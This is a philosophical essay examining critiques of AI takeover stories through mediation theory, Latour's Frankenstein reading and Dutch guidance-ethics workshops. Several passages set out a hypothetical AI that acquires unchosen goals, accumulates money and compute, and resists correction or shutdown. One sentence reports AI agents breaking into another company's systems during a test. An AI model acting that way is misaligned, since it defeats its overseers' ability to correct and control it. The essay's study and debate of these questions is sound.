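We can partly test the premise that takeover stories present AI as an outside threat by reading them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did this for academic writing on existential risk from AI. All three work in technology assessment, which studies how new technologies may affect society and how governments should respond. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work and found 233 results, which they cut to 81 papers by removing duplicates and articles that barely touched on the subject. At least two of the researchers read each paper, using a list of questions about how its authors define AI, how they treat time and probability, and what social conditions they assume.

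Bareis and colleagues found that many authors define AI by comparing it with people. Two popular starting points are the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and games between a person and a machine. Bareis and colleagues argue that such comparisons turn humans and machines into competitors before anyone has given a reason to expect a conflict. The comparisons also reduce both to a list of capabilities, so that people start to look like machines.

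Many of the papers went further and tied the loss of control to inner states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides the future into the time before and after machines become conscious, but admits they may never do so.

This supports the charge that much of the literature misdescribes how humans and AI relate. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks, has a similar tone. It asks whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The "us" here is a humanity that stands apart from those minds and seems to have no internal disagreements.

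But the sample Bareis and colleagues chose may not contain the strongest versions of the argument. They considered only peer-reviewed articles, to ensure some quality control, though they note that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate. That criterion excludes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The argument in its usual form also doesn't require machines to be conscious or to fear death, and Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot involves neither. Showing that some authors imagine machines with human feelings therefore refutes those authors but not Russell's argument.

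The researchers also hold that nobody can verify or falsify these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of extinction itself, since nobody would be around to confirm it, but less true of the steps leading to it. Experimenters can check whether a system that has learned to finish tasks works around attempts to stop it, and whether this behaviour becomes more common as systems improve.

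Their conclusions resemble Verbeek's, but their argument differs. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and institutions embed AI in society. They base this on the quality of the evidence and the need for regulation, and don't claim that humans and machines constitute each other. They even cite Ihde's term "quasi-other" as a symptom of treating machines as human. That is a little unfair to Ihde, who used "quasi" to signal that machines are not fully others, but it shows how much critics of takeover stories can disagree.

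### Restating the argument without an outsider

If the takeover argument needed a complete humanity opposed to an alien machine, it should fail without that opposition. Suppose Verbeek is right that whatever acts is always a hybrid of humans and technology. A company and its AI systems form one such hybrid, and everyone else, with their own devices and institutions, forms many more.

The people in the company build a very capable system and let it pursue goals over long periods, because that is profitable. Their training methods are unreliable, so the system ends up with goals that none of them chose. Instrumental convergence gives it reasons to steer the company towards more money and computing power and to prevent its colleagues from changing its goals. At some point they try to change them and fail. Other companies and governments try to stop the whole enterprise and also fail.

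Every premise of the original argument has a counterpart here, and the outcome is the same. The story now has a system that people made and trained, and that changed the company they work for, instead of an intruder. The argument could still fail if training methods improve or if systems don't pursue goals in this way, but those were already the weak points of the original.

A critic may object that the system in this version is still a unit with goals of its own. That is true, but such a unit need not be an outsider. An employee has her own goals even though her job has shaped many of them, and she can embezzle from the firm that taught her accounting. Here, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards some result when the people around it want something else. The general claim that humans and technologies shape each other can't settle whether AI systems do this. Incidents with AI agents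 bear directly on that question.

The exercise does show that the usual story, in which the machine simply decides and wins, leaves out the people an AI system depends on. Such a system runs on electricity from power stations, on chips from a handful of factories, and under accounts that particular employees control. It would have to keep these people cooperating, deceive them, or find a way to do without them. This is a serious objection to stories of overnight victory, and it follows naturally from thinking in terms of relations.

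This dependence protects people only while it lasts, though, and only if they notice what is happening and act together. Kings depended on peasants for food, but most peasants gained little power from it.

### Monsters and mirrors

Several philosophers outside mediation theory have criticized takeover stories more directly than Verbeek has. In *AI Ethics* (2020), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, connects the fear of superintelligence with older tales about artificial creatures that turn on their makers, including the golem of Jewish legend and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He also finds traces of religious ideas about the end of the world and the soul's escape from the body, especially among transhumanists who hope that AI will let them leave biology behind. He contrasts these stories with Japanese popular culture, which more often portrays robots as helpers.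 Seeing AI as a rival therefore seems to be one culture's habit rather than an inevitable reaction to intelligent machines.

Coeckelbergh's history helps to explain why so many people find the takeover story gripping, but it does not show that any premise of the takeover argument is false. People told stories about great floods long before anyone measured sea levels, and those stories are no reason to doubt the measurements. Shelley's plot is also a poor match for the argument, because her creature becomes violent after everyone rejects him. Latour reads the novel as a warning against abandoning one's creations. In the takeover argument, a system seeks resources because they are useful, and it needs no grievance to do so.

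Where a story comes from matters when the main evidence for it is that many people believe it. Suppose somebody takes AI risk seriously because thousands of people have signed a letter. If half of them would have believed in a robot uprising anyway, because they grew up with films about one, their signatures are much weaker evidence than she thought. She would do better to look at the best-informed signatories' reasons. A list of people who dismiss the risk is weak evidence too, because the story of foolish people who feared every new invention is also old and popular. Some people who feared new inventions were right, including scientists such as Yandell Henderson, who warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison the public.

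Coeckelbergh's more recent worries are mainly political. In *Belgian philosopher*, an interview by the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), he says he is less concerned about "AI becoming conscious or taking over" than about manipulated elections, surveillance, addiction, and the effect of chatbots on children, lonely people and people with mental health problems. He expects these problems to grow as chatbots get better at seeming like a person. He had just joined a panel of forty experts that advises the United Nations on AI, so his ranking of the risks may carry some weight.

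Coeckelbergh's claim differs in kind from Verbeek's because it ranks concerns. In the interview, he says that other things worry him more than takeover, not that takeover is a confused idea. Judging whether he is right would require comparing how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and he gives no estimates. He also fails to separate consciousness from takeover, as do many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues read. But he does have an explicit standard, which mediation theory lacks. He holds that AI is harmful when it undermines the freedom and equality that democracy depends on.

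Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the image of AI as an invader. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares today's AI systems to mirrors. Developers build them from enormous records of what people have said and done, and the systems reproduce patterns from those records without understanding or experiencing anything. She locates the danger in how people respond to the reflection. They may mistake it for a mind, hand over judgements they ought to make themselves, and gradually lose the skill and confidence to make them. Because the records are about the past, a society that relies on them may also repeat old prejudices when it needs to change.

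This sounds like mediation theory, since in both cases a technology alters how people see themselves. But the mirror metaphor assumes that the person is already formed before looking, while Verbeek would say that looking into the mirror partly forms the person. Vallor, who works in virtue ethics, has reasons to keep the person more distinct from the technology. She wants people to cultivate practical wisdom and other virtues, and she can say that a technology is bad because it weakens those virtues.

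Vallor also relies on a claim that mediation theorists do not need, that AI systems are only mirrors. If they are, they have no goals and can't take over anything. The comparison works well for a chatbot that writes a condolence letter out of a million earlier ones, but less well for a system that books a flight, writes and runs a program, or keeps trying after its first attempt fails. Such a system may have learned everything it knows from human records and have no inner life, but people would still have to deal with what it does as well as what it reflects. A defender of the takeover argument can therefore agree with Vallor that AI has no mind and still worry about a takeover.

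### The people missing from the story

Mediation theorists' complaint about separation is weaker than their complaint that writers who describe AI as an intruder may leave out the people who build it, pay for it and decide where to use it. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon, and nine years later he founded an AI company. Readers who picture a demon will ask how humanity can defend itself. They may not ask why a particular company is training a particular system or who allowed it to, even though governments can fine companies or refuse them permits.

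Bareis and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens. In the 81 papers they reviewed, they found little work that took account of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Many authors wrote at length about what machines might one day do, but much less about who would own the data centres.

This complaint holds even if one rejects Verbeek's account of the origin of subjects and objects, but it does not apply to all warnings about takeover. The 2023 letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" speaks of nonhuman minds, but it also asks AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months and adds that such decisions should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". The takeover argument begins with what people will build and permit. A writer who leaves out the builders has presented the argument badly, and can include them without giving up its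 conclusion.

The language of mediation can also hide the people and companies behind AI. The sentence "Humans and AI shape each other" leaves out companies, and it puts the engineer who designs a chatbot and the pensioner who talks to it under the same word, as if both had the same relation to it. The idea that agency belongs to hybrids creates a further difficulty. Arzroomchilar and Novotný illustrate Latour's version of this idea with a shooting, in which the gunman and the gun are both responsible because neither could have killed without the other. An AI company could likewise answer any accusation by saying that its customers, its product and the circumstances all played a part. Verbeek can resist that reply by insisting on the difference between the human and nonhuman elements of a hybrid, but then he has to specify which humans he means.

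In his 2025 speech, Verbeek reported that a group of academics had advised his university on how to avoid giving large technology companies even more influence over its work. He also praised a small team that had built the university's own way into ChatGPT. Staff and students can use the language model without connecting to the other systems of its maker, OpenAI, which Verbeek says protects their privacy and research data. He could recommend a specific change because he had identified a company, its customers and the terms between them. People who warn of a takeover could be equally specific about which company trained the system, what its employees gave it access to, and who could still withdraw that access.

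## What does Latour's reading of Frankenstein say we owe to our creations?

Latour argues that people owe their creations continued attention, especially once something has gone wrong. He blames Victor Frankenstein for running away from his creature, not for making it. Critics of AI takeover stories can use this argument against anyone who greets a new technology with horror, but it equally supports watching AI systems closely and correcting their faults, which many people who fear a takeover want. The parable is much less helpful for a system that resists correction, because Latour assumes that a creator who comes back can still do something about the problem.

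### The crime of running away

Latour's *Love Your Monsters* is an essay about environmental politics and does not mention AI. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, published it in 2011, according to Latour's own bibliography (catalogues and reprints give dates from 2010 to 2012). The longer version, Latour's *It's development, stupid!* (2008), reviews *Break Through*, a book in which Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger urged fellow environmentalists to stop preaching limits. According to *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, the Breakthrough Institute's introduction to the essay, the technologies at stake were genetically modified crops and new kinds of nuclear power.

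In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles a gigantic human figure and brings it to life. He finds it hideous and flees. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a poor family, and it turns to murder after people beat it and drive it away. When they meet on an Alpine glacier, the creature tells Victor that it was good until misery changed it, and that it will be good again if he makes it happy.

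People now call the monster "Frankenstein", and Latour thinks they have also forgotten what its creator, Victor Frankenstein, did wrong. Victor regrets making the creature, but Latour thinks he is confessing to a lesser offence, which hides the greater one of abandoning it. Latour compares modern societies to parents who give up on educating their children. On this view, people who regret an invention and want nothing more to do with it repeat Victor's mistake, because the invention continues to have effects without them.

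### Attachment, mastery and precaution

The parable rests on Latour's view that modern history shows people becoming attached to more and more things. A farmer with a plough could only scratch the surface of the soil, while a biologist can now work on the molecular machinery of the bacteria in it, which gives the biologist more power and also more to look after. Modern people, Latour says, describe the same history as emancipation, in which science and technology free humanity from nature and scientists learn to separate facts from values.

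Latour explains the word "environment" in the same way. Hardly anyone used it while room for waste seemed unlimited, and it became common once the consequences came back, for example as global warming. Latour considers their return normal, though someone who believed in emancipation will find it monstrous. He adds that conservationists have to intervene more and more, and in ever greater detail, to keep a park natural enough for its visitors.

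This sounds much like co-shaping, but Latour draws an obligation from it. In Verbeek's example, an ultrasound scan gives parents decisions they did not ask for. Latour would add that whoever introduced the scan has to keep dealing with those decisions.

Latour also thinks people misunderstand mastery. Descartes hoped that science would make us masters and possessors of nature. Environmentalists usually object to that ambition, while Latour objects to the belief that a master has no more worries. In his view, masters always depend on their dependents. His model is the Christian God, who became human to save what he had made. The point doesn't require the theology, since the owner of a dam also has to inspect it for as long as it holds back water.

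Latour's main practical example is the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a danger before scientists are certain of it. France adopted it after several scandals. In one, during the 1980s, hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with the AIDS virus while French officials waited for experts to agree about the safety of donated blood. Opponents say the principle forbids all innovation. Many environmentalists read it the same way and approve, because they want proof that a new technology is harmless before anyone uses it. Latour rejects this reading and takes the principle to mean that people who start something must follow its unexpected consequences "through all the way".

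His example supports a stricter conclusion than he draws. The patients needed someone to stop giving them the suspect blood without waiting for the experts to agree. Following consequences through can therefore require people to abstain from a particular act, even if it does not require them to give up blood transfusion.

### Latour's doubts about his own slogan

Nordhaus and Shellenberger chose the title "Love Your Monsters" for Latour's essay and for a collection of essays by several writers. In their introduction, the Breakthrough Institute's *Love Your Monsters Ebook*, they call on readers to embrace human power, technology and modernization "once and for all". They present Latour as warning against rejecting technologies at the first sign of trouble. Some hostile readers understood him similarly, and Neyrat, in *The "Political Ecology" of Bruno Latour*, criticizes the essay for promoting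 technological development.

In June 2015, Latour spoke at a Breakthrough Institute meeting in California about *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, whose authors hoped that technology would let people prosper while using less of nature. In the published talk, *Fifty Shades of Green*, Latour (2015) doubts that his audience had fully understood his argument about monsters. He compares the manifesto's programme to an electronic cigarette, which lets a smoker carry on as before with a doctor's blessing. He also complains that the manifesto treats humans as if they were alone on stage and could hand out land and money as they pleased. He compares the situation instead to *Life of Pi*, in which a boy shares a lifeboat with a tiger. Pi would prefer a boat without the tiger, but Latour thinks it would be criminal to behave as if the tiger made no difference.

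One participant suggested that everybody move on from the "doomsday mood". Latour replied that catastrophism "is not a fancy of human imagination", because the Earth now reacts quickly and violently to what people do. He suspected that those who complain about apocalyptic talk believe nothing will ever happen to them.

Critics of AI takeover stories can therefore borrow Latour's complaint about creators who run away, but not the idea that people who warn of catastrophe have merely lost their nerve. Nobody can cite him in support of the warnings either. The tiger in the boat is a good image of what people fear from AI, but he was talking about the climate, where scientists have measured the change, whereas the case for an AI takeover still depends on disputed premises about how future systems will behave.

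### Who the monster works for

In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton, an Australian philosopher who writes about climate change, answers Latour's essay by rewriting the plot of *Frankenstein*. Professor Waldman, the chemistry teacher who encourages Victor in Shelley's novel, makes the monster in Hamilton's version, and Victor is only his nervous assistant. Victor runs away and has a breakdown, but then devotes his life to repairing the damage. Waldman, delighted with his work, sends the monster out to destroy things, has more monsters made, and admits no harm.

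Hamilton concludes that Latour blames the wrong people. Environmentalists who repent are at least trying to make amends, and they have little power. The danger comes from the people the monster serves, so the enemy is "not oil but Exxon". Latour sorts people by whether they want to retreat from nature or engage with it, and Hamilton would also sort them by their attitude to power. He calls for a pause for people to work out which technologies they want, and he expects a rush to solutions to produce only more technology.

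He also points out that attention cannot repair everything. Being relaxed about unintended consequences does not bring back the dead or an extinct species, and carbon dioxide disturbs the climate for millennia. This is a serious gap in Latour's argument, because a promise to follow consequences through is of little use if nothing can be done about them.

Hamilton is especially critical of those who stay close to Waldman and appeal to his better nature. He considers smuggling a code of ethics into the laboratory a surrender. This criticism would also apply to Verbeek's accompaniment and to safety researchers who work for AI companies. It is too sweeping, because someone inside a company can find faults that outsiders never see. But Hamilton is right that finding a fault achieves little if the employer is free to ignore it.

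The new plot illustrates well the complaint that takeover stories leave out the companies behind AI, but it is a poor match for the takeover argument itself. Hamilton's monster does what Waldman wants, and Hamilton writes that only a monster's creators can control it. According to the takeover argument, even the creators might not be able to. If training methods are unreliable, a kind and sensible professor could still end up with a system that pursues goals he never chose. Replacing Waldman would help against people who use AI to dominate others, but it would not by itself give anyone control of the system.

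By 2015 Hamilton and Latour had moved closer in their views. At the same meeting in California, Hamilton called the ecomodernists' outlook an anachronism, which Latour found cruel but accurate. Latour told his hosts that he would join their movement only after seeing a detailed list of their friends and enemies. In effect, he was asking who played the role of Waldman, Frankenstein's chemistry professor, for them.

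### Caring enough, and for whom

The American political theorist Langdon Winner found neglect at the centre of the novel before Latour did. He titled the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology* (1977) "Frankenstein's Problem", and described the problem as that of things "created but not in a context of sufficient care". Winner asked for more than Latour did. He wanted technologies that people without expert training can understand and alter, and to judge each technology partly by how dependent it makes them.

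He also suggested that people occasionally disconnect a technology to learn what it has changed and whether they can still manage without it. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machines, although his aim was knowledge, not destruction. A hospital could try it by running for a day without the software that schedules its operations. If no one on staff can still draw up a schedule, the managers have learned something they would not have learned by caring for the software.

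More recent feminist work on technology, such as María Puig de la Bellacasa's *Matters of Care* (2017), treats care as ambivalent rather than simply good. An overprotective parent's care can harm a child, and engineers who love a project may keep it going long after they should have ended it.

A dispute at Google shows why it matters who the care is for. In 2018, employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to automate the analysis of drone video. An engineer who cared only about the software would have tried to make it recognize vehicles and people more accurately. The protesters thought taking responsibility meant refusing to help. Academics who supported them thought greater accuracy would make things worse, because they regarded the drone programme as arguably illegal already.

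Latour's parable has trouble with this case because it concentrates on the creator and the creature, and the people under the drones are neither. In the novel, the creature's victims include Victor's young brother, who had no part in making or abandoning it. Latour could fairly reply that the deaths are among the consequences Victor had a duty to follow. But then the duty of care is mainly a duty to other people, and affection for the creation may interfere with it.

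### Fear and care in AI development

Around the novel's 200th anniversary in January 2018, an essay in The Conversation applied Latour's lesson to Silicon Valley. It describes technologists who had turned against their own work, such as Justin Rosenstein, who helped invent Facebook's "like" button and later deleted the app from his phone. It compares Elon Musk to Victor because he hoped to settle Mars, partly as a refuge in case AI went wrong on Earth. But it calls OpenAI, which Musk had helped found to develop safer AI, closer to what Latour had in mind.

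The parable can easily support work on AI risk. Musk backed OpenAI because he was afraid of AI, and parents who worry about a child usually watch it more closely. Latour criticizes Frankenstein for abandoning his creature, not for being afraid of it, so the criticism doesn't apply to a researcher who expects a disaster and therefore spends years testing how AI systems behave when someone tries to correct them. A company that releases a system, collects the fees and treats whatever follows as its customers' problem is open to the criticism even if nobody there is afraid of anything.

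It is harder to say whether OpenAI was a case of care. Musk left its board in February 2018, and the organization became one of the leading commercial developers of AI. A follower of Latour could say that OpenAI stayed with its creation, while a follower of Hamilton could say that Waldman had hired the worried students. Both descriptions fit the facts, so we can't use the parable to choose between them. We would need to know what the company did when its researchers found a problem, and what it was willing to give up to fix it.

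The essay in The Conversation also argues that loving monsters requires broad agreement on when they are misbehaving and what to do about it. It blames Latour for undermining that agreement by treating objectivity as a sham throughout his career. This is unfair because, according to the Breakthrough Institute, he held that scientists construct facts and that the facts are no less true for it. But the condition is real, and it is hard to meet with AI. A chatbot that flatters people may seem friendly to its users and defective to a psychologist. Developers who want to correct such a chatbot first need a test that others accept, and they may have to apply that test against the wishes of satisfied customers.

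### A creature that resists correction

Latour's comparison with children works best for a technology that goes wrong and then improves with attention. A leaking reactor, for example, does not resist repair. In the takeover argument, by contrast, a capable system has reasons to prevent people from changing its goals, because the change would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Whether future systems will be corrigible is an open question that can't be settled with the parable.

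In the novel, the creature's promise to reform offers little comfort, because it has already killed by then and it wants something from Victor. Readers have better evidence of its good nature in its earlier habit of secretly gathering firewood for a poor family. Developers are in a worse position than those readers, because neither an AI system's good conduct in training nor its assurances would settle what it will do once it has more power.

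Even in Latour's account, care does not guarantee a good outcome. In the longer version of his essay, Latour writes the confession that Victor should have made: he ought not to have abandoned the creature, and then "it might have come along fine". Company is a plausible remedy for a creature that became violent through loneliness. But the takeover argument does not trace the danger to neglect. Attentive developers could spend years on a system and still give it the wrong goals, so they would need better methods as well as more devotion.

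Latour also leaves out the part of the novel that bears most directly on this problem. The creature asks Victor to make it a companion and promises that the two will leave for South America and never trouble anyone again. Victor agrees and starts work, but then worries that the new creature, as a reasoning being, "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". He tears the unfinished body apart, and in revenge the first creature kills his best friend and his bride. On his deathbed, Victor grants that he had a duty to make his creature happy, but says he owed more to his fellow humans and was right to refuse it a companion.

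Readers may doubt Victor's judgment of his own conduct, since he was guessing about the second creature and breaking his promise led to two deaths. Still, his question is sensible to ask before making anything that can reason and act. *Love Your Monsters* leaves no room for it, because Latour begins with a creature that already exists. A duty to look after one's children does not require anyone to have them. Someone who doubts that she could care for a child may decently decide not to have one, and a laboratory that doubts it could correct a system may decide not to build it, because neither decision abandons anybody.

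If a laboratory does go ahead, most of the care has to come early. Its staff can practise correcting systems that are still too weak to do much damage, and they can limit what a system can reach until they understand it better. Winner's experiments with disconnection would help with part of the problem. They test whether people, in a hospital for example, can live without a system, but they don't show whether a more capable system would resist being switched off.

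Labourdette (2025), in *Caring for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that people care for AI by tending to their relationships with it and with one another, rather than by controlling it. This may be good advice about a chatbot that somebody uses to write letters, but much of caring for small children is controlling them, as when a parent grabs the arm of a toddler running towards a road. Parents give up that control gradually, partly because they have watched the child's judgement improve, and partly because a grown child will be one person among many of roughly equal strength, with police and courts to deal with the worst cases. A superintelligent system would have no equals to restrain it, so its developers can't use the comparison with parenthood to judge when it would be safe to give up control.

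## What is it to accompany a technology, and does that allow stopping one?

To accompany a technology is to raise moral questions about it together with the people who design, introduce and use it, while they can still change it. Verbeek contrasts this with assessment, in which an ethicist stands outside and declares the technology acceptable or unacceptable. He says an accompanier may still reject a technology, but the method he helped to develop makes refusal unlikely. The method also deals with particular applications, while recent calls to pause AI concern models that may not have any application yet. Accompaniment is compatible with a halt if somebody sets the conditions for stopping in advance and has the power to enforce them.

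### From assessing to accompanying

Verbeek set out the proposal in *Accompanying Technology* (2010). Philosophers of technology had turned to ethics around 2000, and he thought they had often brought back the separation between technology and society that earlier empirical studies tried to overcome. Verbeek (2013) acknowledges in *Technology design as experimental ethics* that he borrowed the concept of accompaniment from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, whose book *Entre symboles et technosciences* came out in 1996. He doesn't explain there what Hottois meant by it, so it is hard to tell how much Verbeek changed it.

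In the 2013 essay, Verbeek writes that being "against" technology makes as little sense as being against gravity or language, since all three are part of the basis of human life. This is reasonable about technology as a whole, but ethicists seldom have to judge it as a whole. Unlike gravity, a particular technology is something people can refuse, as when a hospital cancels an order for software. Verbeek allows for this, saying that some relations with technology are worse than others and that people can still reject a technology.

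If people are never outside technology, it is unclear from what position they could criticize it. Verbeek finds an answer in Michel Foucault's lecture *What is Enlightenment?* Foucault complained of a kind of blackmail in which anyone who questioned the Enlightenment was suspected of opposing reason and democracy. Verbeek thinks philosophers who blur the line between humans and machines are similarly suspected of having given up on ethics. Foucault responded to the blackmail by reinterpreting Kant. While Kant had asked under what conditions people use their reason legitimately, Foucault asked how people had become who they are, and which of the things they take to be universal and necessary are accidents of history. He called this a limit attitude.

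Foucault uses "limit" to mean the edge of a situation, the furthest that people can get from it while still in it, rather than a line that nobody may cross. Verbeek applies this idea to devices, asking where their influence comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. Someone who feels guilty about walking only 8,000 steps a day might learn that the usual target of 10,000 comes from the marketing of a Japanese pedometer in the 1960s. She still owns the step counter and it still affects her, but she can now decide what to make of the number.

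### A triage algorithm for heart patients

In the Netherlands, accompaniment is practised in a workshop that lasts about three hours. ECP, a Dutch platform for discussing the digital society, set up a working group, chaired by Verbeek, to turn his theory into a procedure. *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (Verbeek and Tijink 2019), which ECP translated as *Guidance ethics approach*, describes the result. Participants first hear how an application works and where people will use it. They then list who is affected, what the effects might be and which values are at stake. Finally, they split into groups and propose changes to the technology, its surroundings and its users' behaviour. The Dutch health ministry commissioned a manual for care institutions, Tijink and de Jongste's *Handleiding voor AI in de zorg* (2022).

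One workshop concerned a triage algorithm at Leiden University Medical Center. ECP's *Verslag van de workshop The Box en AI* (2020) describes patients recovering from a heart attack who take home a box containing a blood-pressure monitor, scales, a step counter and an electrocardiogram recorder. Staff used to take these measurements only at outpatient visits, four times a year. About 300 patients were now sending in data every day, more than the specialist nurses could comfortably check, so the hospital was training an algorithm to sort the data and advise the nurses what to look at first. The workshop's sixteen participants included two patients, two specialist nurses, a cardiologist, a data scientist and an ethicist from the hospital.

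An assessor would ask whether the algorithm is accurate, safe and respectful of privacy. An accompanier would also ask how it will change the nurses' work and the patients' lives. In his 2013 essay, Verbeek borrows a scheme from the design researcher Nynke Tromp, who sorts the influences of technology by how strong and how visible they are. A red or green label beside a patient's name is a visible and fairly weak influence on a nurse, since she can ignore it. The same label could be a strong and hidden influence on a patient at the bottom of the list, since nobody might look at his readings that day and he may not know that there is a list.

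Several of the Leiden proposals dealt with this problem at the design stage. The participants wanted nurses to be able to click through from the algorithm's advice to each patient's readings. They preferred too many warnings to too few, although they knew staff start to ignore constant alarms. They also warned that a model trained on one group of patients might be biased, and asked the developers to update it as the patients changed.

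They proposed that the hospital start using the algorithm only after somebody had shown that care would be at least as good as before. They also wanted staff to discuss how to use the time it saved. This discussion was important because one of their worries was that nurses would see less of their patients, and the hospital could use the spare hours either for longer conversations or to give each nurse more patients.

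Once the algorithm was in use, staff would look at some patients at random, whatever it advised. This is a good safeguard because nurses who checked only the patients near the top of the list would never find out whom the algorithm had wrongly put at the bottom. The nurses' findings would go back into the model. The participants also wanted the hospital to ask patients regularly about their experience, and some wondered whether daily measuring would make people think about their illness too much. Verbeek had raised the same worry about a system that coaches people with chronic lung disease. He suggested that its designers could limit patients to checking their condition twice a day, and that the rules for using it could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

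The person who had brought the Leiden case singled out one idea as new to her, that patients could choose whether the algorithm assesses them. This is an odd success for Verbeek's theory, because in 2013 he criticized Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* for relying on opt-outs, which he thought left the boundary between people and technology intact. But people sometimes have good reason to want that boundary. A patient who distrusts the algorithm is better off if he can opt out and still have a nurse read his measurements.

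Multistability makes this kind of planning difficult. Ihde raised this objection in a symposium on *Moralizing Technology*, which opens with Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. He doubted that designers could build good moral effects into technologies, which left only "muddling through". Verbeek conceded that the effects are unpredictable, but replied that designers can make an educated guess and therefore ought to. The Leiden proposals partly meet Ihde's objection, because random checks are most useful when the designers have guessed wrong.

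### Whether an accompanier can say no

Verbeek and Tijink want people to ask "how?" before "yes or no?", because they think an early verdict stops people from looking for better options. One of their examples is a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. They would begin by asking how to develop and use such robots in line with the values of good care, rather than whether we may leave the care of vulnerable people to machines. They add that the answer to "how?" can still be "not", because it is better not to use a technology that turns out to be incompatible with our values. But they believe ethicists can rarely halt a development.

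The condition proposed in Leiden shows how accompanying a technology could lead to a decision not to use it. The algorithm would stay out of the clinic unless someone could show that care with it was at least as good as care without it. But the participants could only propose this, and the hospital was free to ignore them. The patients said they hoped somebody would take up the group's suggestions.

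Another hospital workshop gives more reason for doubt. ECP's *Verslag werksessie 'Voorspellen postoperatieve ligduur'* (2021) concerns an algorithm that predicts how long patients will stay after planned surgery, so that fewer beds stand empty. The participants saw serious dangers, including that staff might treat a prediction as a deadline, surgeons might hurry, and the hospital might turn away the kinds of patients who tend to stay longer. Yet in the closing discussion they praised the workshop's method for its positive focus, which kept them from getting stuck on "fatal flaws" and other objections that kill ideas. One said the method really invites you to think about how to make the application succeed.

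That attitude is useful if the application deserves to succeed, but somebody deciding whether to stop needs to find any fatal flaw. The group's composition made such flaws harder to find. Care staff were busy with the COVID-19 epidemic, and the participant list includes no nurse, surgeon or patient. Most participants worked in computing, AI or project management. This was one workshop in a difficult year, and the Leiden group was much better balanced, but the two reports suggest that the answer depends a good deal on who attends.

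The method's origins raise a similar question. The working group included ministries, the police, care institutions and universities, as well as Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the Dutch telecoms company KPN. A Facebook representative contributed the company's news feed as one of four cases. Verbeek and Tijink write that its algorithm moves up things people really don't want to miss, such as wedding and baby photos, though they also mention misinformation and polarizing content. This doesn't prove that the companies weakened the method, and without them the group would have known less about the feed. But a company that supplies the case and later chooses which proposals to adopt has a lot of influence over whether anyone rejects the technology.

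*Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022) argues that philosophy of technology needs a political turn more than an ethical one. It follows the philosopher Jacques Rancière, who held that the ultimate goal of ethics is consensus. Workshops that ask participants to agree on the three most important values fit this description. Refusing a technology usually leaves somebody worse off, often the people who have paid for it. They are unlikely to agree to the refusal, so stopping them may take a regulator, a court or a strike.

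Verbeek does not seem to think that accompaniment can do everything. His slides for a talk on AI and nuclear technology, *Guidance ethics as enabling infrastructure*, list guidance ethics alongside a "negative ethics" that protects people from harm by setting boundaries. Tijink's slides *Ethische kracht in de praktijk* (2023) describe accompaniment as "positive, not negative", so on this division somebody else has to set the boundaries. Nuclear power already works roughly like this, with engineers who improve a reactor from within and an inspector who can order them to shut it down.

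Foucault's limit attitude could also make refusal easier than Verbeek and Tijink suggest. It questions what seems necessary, and the claim that nobody can stop AI is an obvious thing to question. A company that says it has to train a larger model because its rivals will is describing a real constraint, but people created that constraint through investment, competition and law, and they might be able to change it. In the introduction to a later book, *De techniek staat voor iets*, Tijink and Verbeek give examples of technologies that people left alone. The electric car went unused for decades after its invention, and most people ignored Second Life, a virtual world that had attracted large investments. They also call the control of technology an illusion. Their examples do not quite contradict this, since nobody decided on society's behalf to drop either technology, but they do show that a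 technology's existence doesn't force people to develop it.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. No prominent mediation theorist seems to have taken a public position on the letter. In their book, Tijink and Verbeek mention warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI might escape human control, and place these warnings in a long tradition of treating people and technology as opponents, which goes back to the Greek myth of Icarus.

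According to the IT magazine Computable, the letter's supporters included Harari and Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology in Delft. Van den Hoven is not a mediation theorist, but he has long argued for designing technologies around moral values, so someone who works on design can evidently also support a pause.

The letter's supporters also gave reasons that an accompanier could accept. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, the computer scientist Holger Hoos says he signed so that people could use the pause to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation was needed. The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to write safety protocols in the meantime. These are questions about how to continue, and pausing to answer them does not mean judging AI from outside. Someone who accompanies a technology will sometimes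 need more time than its developers want to allow.

The method is harder to apply to the letter's target. Verbeek and Tijink want to discuss a particular kind of technology in a particular setting, such as feeding robots in a home for disabled people, and they say that general discussions of AI become relevant only when they touch on practice. But a model still in training has no users and no fixed setting. It could end up in a hospital, a call centre or an army. If accompaniers wait to see where people use it, they will miss anything that goes wrong before then. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

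One way around this is to treat the laboratory as the setting. A training run has engineers, security staff and managers whose habits affect the model and who adapt to it in turn. They also make decisions long before the model has any customers. Accompaniment would then have to begin inside AI companies.

### Pauses and evaluators in 2026

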